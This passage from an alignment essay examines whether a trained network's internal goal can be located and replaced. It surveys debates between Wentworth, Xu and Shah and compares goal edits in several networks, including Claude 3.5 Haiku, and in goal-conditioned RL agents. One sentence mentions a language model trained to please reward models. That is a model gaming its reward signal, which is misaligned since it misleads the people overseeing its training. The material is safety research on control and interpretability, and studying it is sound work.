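The small networks contain both kinds of heuristic. The tree-climbing transformer's fallback rule of avoiding leaves depends on the shape of the trees and not on the goal, as Wentworth would predict. Leela's late layers favour cautious moves, which help it win ordinary games but would be a poor guide for a player trying to lose.

Xu compares random sorting with quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, to illustrate how generality reduces efficiency. Shuffling ten items until they happen to be in order takes about 3.6 million attempts on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons. But quicksort can sort by size, date or name if someone changes the rule for comparing two items. It exploits the structure that all orderings share, so the example supports Wentworth's view at least as much as Xu's. The endgame tables are a better example of knowledge that serves only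 one goal.

Other commenters accept that specialized systems will often be faster. One replies that the most dangerous AIs will be general ones, which can't rely so heavily on specialized heuristics. Another thinks a retargeted AI could pursue human values inefficiently but well enough if competition isn't too intense. Xu answers that even moderate competition matters when the gap in ability is large. No experiment on these networks measures that gap, because none compares an edited network with one trained for the new goal.

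### The plans that never come up

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that most of a system's capability comes from choosing between plans. A system limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or even a million, and pick the best. Most of its capability would then come from whatever proposes the plans, and changing the standard for choosing among them might achieve little.

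If one in a thousand of the plans proposed for the old goal also serves the new one, a batch of ten plans has about a 1% chance of including a suitable plan. A batch of 1,000 has about a 63% chance, and a batch of a million would almost certainly include one. For a very different goal, the proportion of suitable plans could be far smaller.

Wentworth thinks this objection is based on a view of search as guessing whole plans and discarding the bad ones. He argues that people planning a trip mostly work with constraints and subproblems, and that a system that works this way would also propose different plans when its goal changes. His answer is convincing only if the part of the system that proposes plans receives the goal. In the tree-climbing transformer, it does. In the Sokoban agent, it can receive any arrangement of targets, but not a goal such as keeping boxes off them.

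### Whether there is a general search to find

Shah also gives the second assumption a low prior probability. It is a specific claim about how intelligence works, he argues, and the arguments for it are too weak to raise that probability much. He describes two systems that people might have in mind:

- In one, the whole system is a search for a single goal. Training would then have every reason to build goal-specific heuristics into it.
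- In the other, the search is a subroutine. Another part of the system sets a subgoal, hands it to the search and carries out the result. The important goal may then lie in the part that sets the subgoals.

Wentworth has something like the subroutine in mind, but he expects subgoals to be set largely by the search, which calls itself on smaller problems. Researchers would retarget only the "outermost call" and let the system keep choosing its own subgoals. Shah accepts that a trained system could work this way and sees no strong reason why retargeting would then fail. But he expects real systems to be more closely tuned to their training and to rely less on search.

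Wentworth and Shah also disagree about whether a human brain could be redirected to a new goal. Wentworth points out that employees can take on many unfamiliar jobs, and he thinks that someone who could read and edit a brain could fix its search on one target. The result would be very unlike a normal person, since most people act largely from habit. Shah expects that the edit wouldn't work. Nobody can run this test, but the disagreement shows that flexible behaviour alone doesn't settle whether there is a single goal to replace. For AI models, doing better with longer reasoning doesn't settle it either.

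Shah's other concern is that retargeting needs interpretability tools good enough to identify both a concept and a search process, while other schemes can use weaker tools. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one could point out that its opponent's activations suggest thoughts about making a pathogen, even if nobody understood how the rest of the opponent worked. A commenter adds that researchers who could read a search process's target but not replace it could still restart training and try to produce a better one.

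### Where planning and replaceable goals occur

The proposal requires a network that works out how to reach its goal and stores that goal where researchers can change it. The table compares the main cases on both points.

| Network | What researchers changed | Planning | Separate goal variable | Reach of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-climbing transformer | Goal in the prompt | Look-ahead, without evaluation of the path | Yes, copied from the prompt | Any leaf, in new trees |
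| Leela | Preference among moves | Look-ahead in tactical puzzles | None found | More puzzles solved out of 10,000 |
| Sokoban agent | Route | Yes, but with limited evidence of evaluation | None found | Most purpose-built levels, and about half of box edits on hard ones |
| Maze agent | Location of the goal | Not shown | Partly, across several channels | Squares outside the training region, unreliably |
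| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned word | Look-ahead, and preparation for the word in some couplets | Yes, for one line | 70% of edited lines in a sample of 25 poems |
| Open language models | Rhyme sound | Some preparation, possibly only late in the line | A stored sound, usually at the end of the previous line | New rhyme sounds in most models, with varying success |

Planning and replaceable goals don't reliably occur together. The evidence of planning is strongest for the Sokoban agent, but that agent has no known goal variable. The maze agent's goal can be partly moved, but the agent hasn't been shown to plan. The tree-climbing transformer and Haiku come closest to having both. Each represents a later step and works towards it, but neither has been shown to form a sequence of actions and evaluate its outcome. So no network in the table has been shown to have everything that Wentworth's proposal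 requires.

The networks with a separate goal variable were all trained on varying goals, while Leela was trained only to win. This fits the compression argument, according to which a network gains little from representing a goal separately if that goal never changes.

However, the Sokoban agent's targets also varied, and it seems to represent them in several places. Varied goals may make a goal variable useful to a network without making it easy to edit. The comparison also covers only a few networks, and researchers haven't searched each one equally thoroughly for a goal variable. For example, nobody has searched Leela for one with the methods used on the maze agent.

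The last column can't rank the networks, because the studies share no measure of how competently a network pursues a new goal.

### Four changes that all look like redirection

People sometimes describe all these edits as "redirecting" a network, but they change different things. Suppose a delivery robot chooses its plan by the rule

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P}\ \sum_i w_i\, f_i(p, g)$$

Here $P$ is the set of plans it considers and $g$ is the delivery address. Each $f_i$ scores a plan on some quality, such as whether it reaches the address or how quiet its streets are, and $w_i$ is the weight of that quality. The networks may not compute anything this simple, but the rule lets us distinguish four possible edits.

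Changing the *route* removes some plans from $P$ or adds others. If a street is closed, the robot takes another one to the same address. Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's route in this way while its targets stayed the same.

Changing the *target* replaces $g$ with another value of the same kind, so the robot delivers to a different address. Haiku's planned word is the clearest internal example, and the maze agent's goal location is a less reliable one. For the tree-climbing transformer, the only evidence comes from changing the prompt.

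Changing a *preference* alters one of the weights $w_i$. The robot still delivers the parcel but accepts a longer trip for quieter streets. Sandmann and colleagues' steering of Leela changed a preference in this sense. A large enough change can look like a new goal. If quiet streets mattered enough, the robot might never leave the depot. To tell whether a network has a new goal or has only stopped pursuing its old one, researchers would have to test whether it can overcome obstacles to the new goal.

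Installing a *new kind of goal* means adding a quality that the rule didn't include. For example, the robot might start repairing the streets instead of delivering parcels. None of the edits in the table achieves this. Making Leela play skilfully to lose would be closer. Researchers have weakened an unwanted goal in a language model trained to please reward models, but suppressing one goal doesn't show that another can replace it.

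Wentworth's proposal would usually need this last kind of change, since training is unlikely to have already used "do what the user intends" as the internal goal. He could reply that a new kind of goal is just another input to a truly general search process, so setting it would be no different from giving the robot a new address. The disagreement is then about what range of goals the variable can hold.

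The variables that researchers have found so far hold only the kinds of thing that varied in training: a node, a location, a word or a sound. The sceptics would expect this, but it is weak evidence against the proposal because these networks had no use for broader goals. Language models are a better place to look because their prompts already set many kinds of goals, although the rhyme experiments located only the goal for a single line.

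Researchers could test this more directly by training an agent on several kinds of instruction, such as reaching a square, avoiding a square, and visiting two squares in order. They would leave out one combination, perhaps reaching one square while avoiding another. They could then try to write the missing instruction into the agent's goal variable and compare its performance with that of an agent trained on the instruction from the start. Success would show that the variable can represent instructions the first agent was not trained on, and the gap between the two agents would measure the loss in performance that concerns Xu.

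### An agent built to take a goal

In *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, designers give an agent a goal as one of its inputs, so researchers don't have to find out whether training created a place for it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a method of this kind that uses no rewards. The agent receives a single state to reach, such as a position in a four-room maze, and has to find its own way there.

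The method learns a vector $\psi(s)$ for each state $s$, including $\psi(g)$ for the goal. It also learns a vector $\phi(s,a)$ that stands for the states likely to follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. When there is a fixed list of actions, the agent chooses among them with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\phi(s,a')^\top\psi(g)/\tau}}$$

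The agent therefore favours actions that lead to states resembling the goal, and $\tau$ controls how strongly. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, going left scores 0.2, and going right scores 0.6. The agent goes right about 98% of the time. If an edit makes the states on the left match the goal exactly, going left scores 1.0 and the agent goes left about 98% of the time instead.

Bastankhah and colleagues tried edits like this in a continuous version of the four-room maze. When they gave a patch of the top right room the same vector as the goal, the agent visited that room much more often. It frequently detoured through the patch even when it reached the real goal. When they gave every state in one room the opposite vector, $-\psi(g)$, the agent avoided the room and found other routes to the goal.

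The first edit gives the agent an additional place to seek, which is still the kind of goal it was trained on. The second changes its route. Neither gives the agent a new kind of goal, even though it was designed with a separate goal input. Such an input makes redirection easier, but its design still limits which goals it can take.

In the continuous maze, a separate network learns to choose actions from the similarity scores. Unlike the edits to finished networks, changing these scores probably works at least partly by changing what that network learns. Bastankhah and colleagues report that the agent avoided the edited room both during and after training, but they describe these experiments as preliminary.

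Their results also reveal a difficulty with choosing a goal by its internal representation. At the start of training, nearly all states have similar vectors, so most of the maze has vectors close to the goal's. As the agent explores areas without finding the goal, the vectors for those areas become less similar to the goal's, and Bastankhah and colleagues prove that this similarity falls to zero under simplifying assumptions. After the agent finds the goal, the vectors for states along the successful path become more similar to the goal's.

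The same goal vector can therefore lead the agent to different places at different stages of training. When Bastankhah and colleagues placed a partly trained agent near the goal, it went to the closest region that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. The meaning of a concept chosen as an AI's target could similarly shift as the AI learns. Repeating the edit throughout training, as Wentworth suggests, would correct this only if researchers could tell that the meaning had changed.
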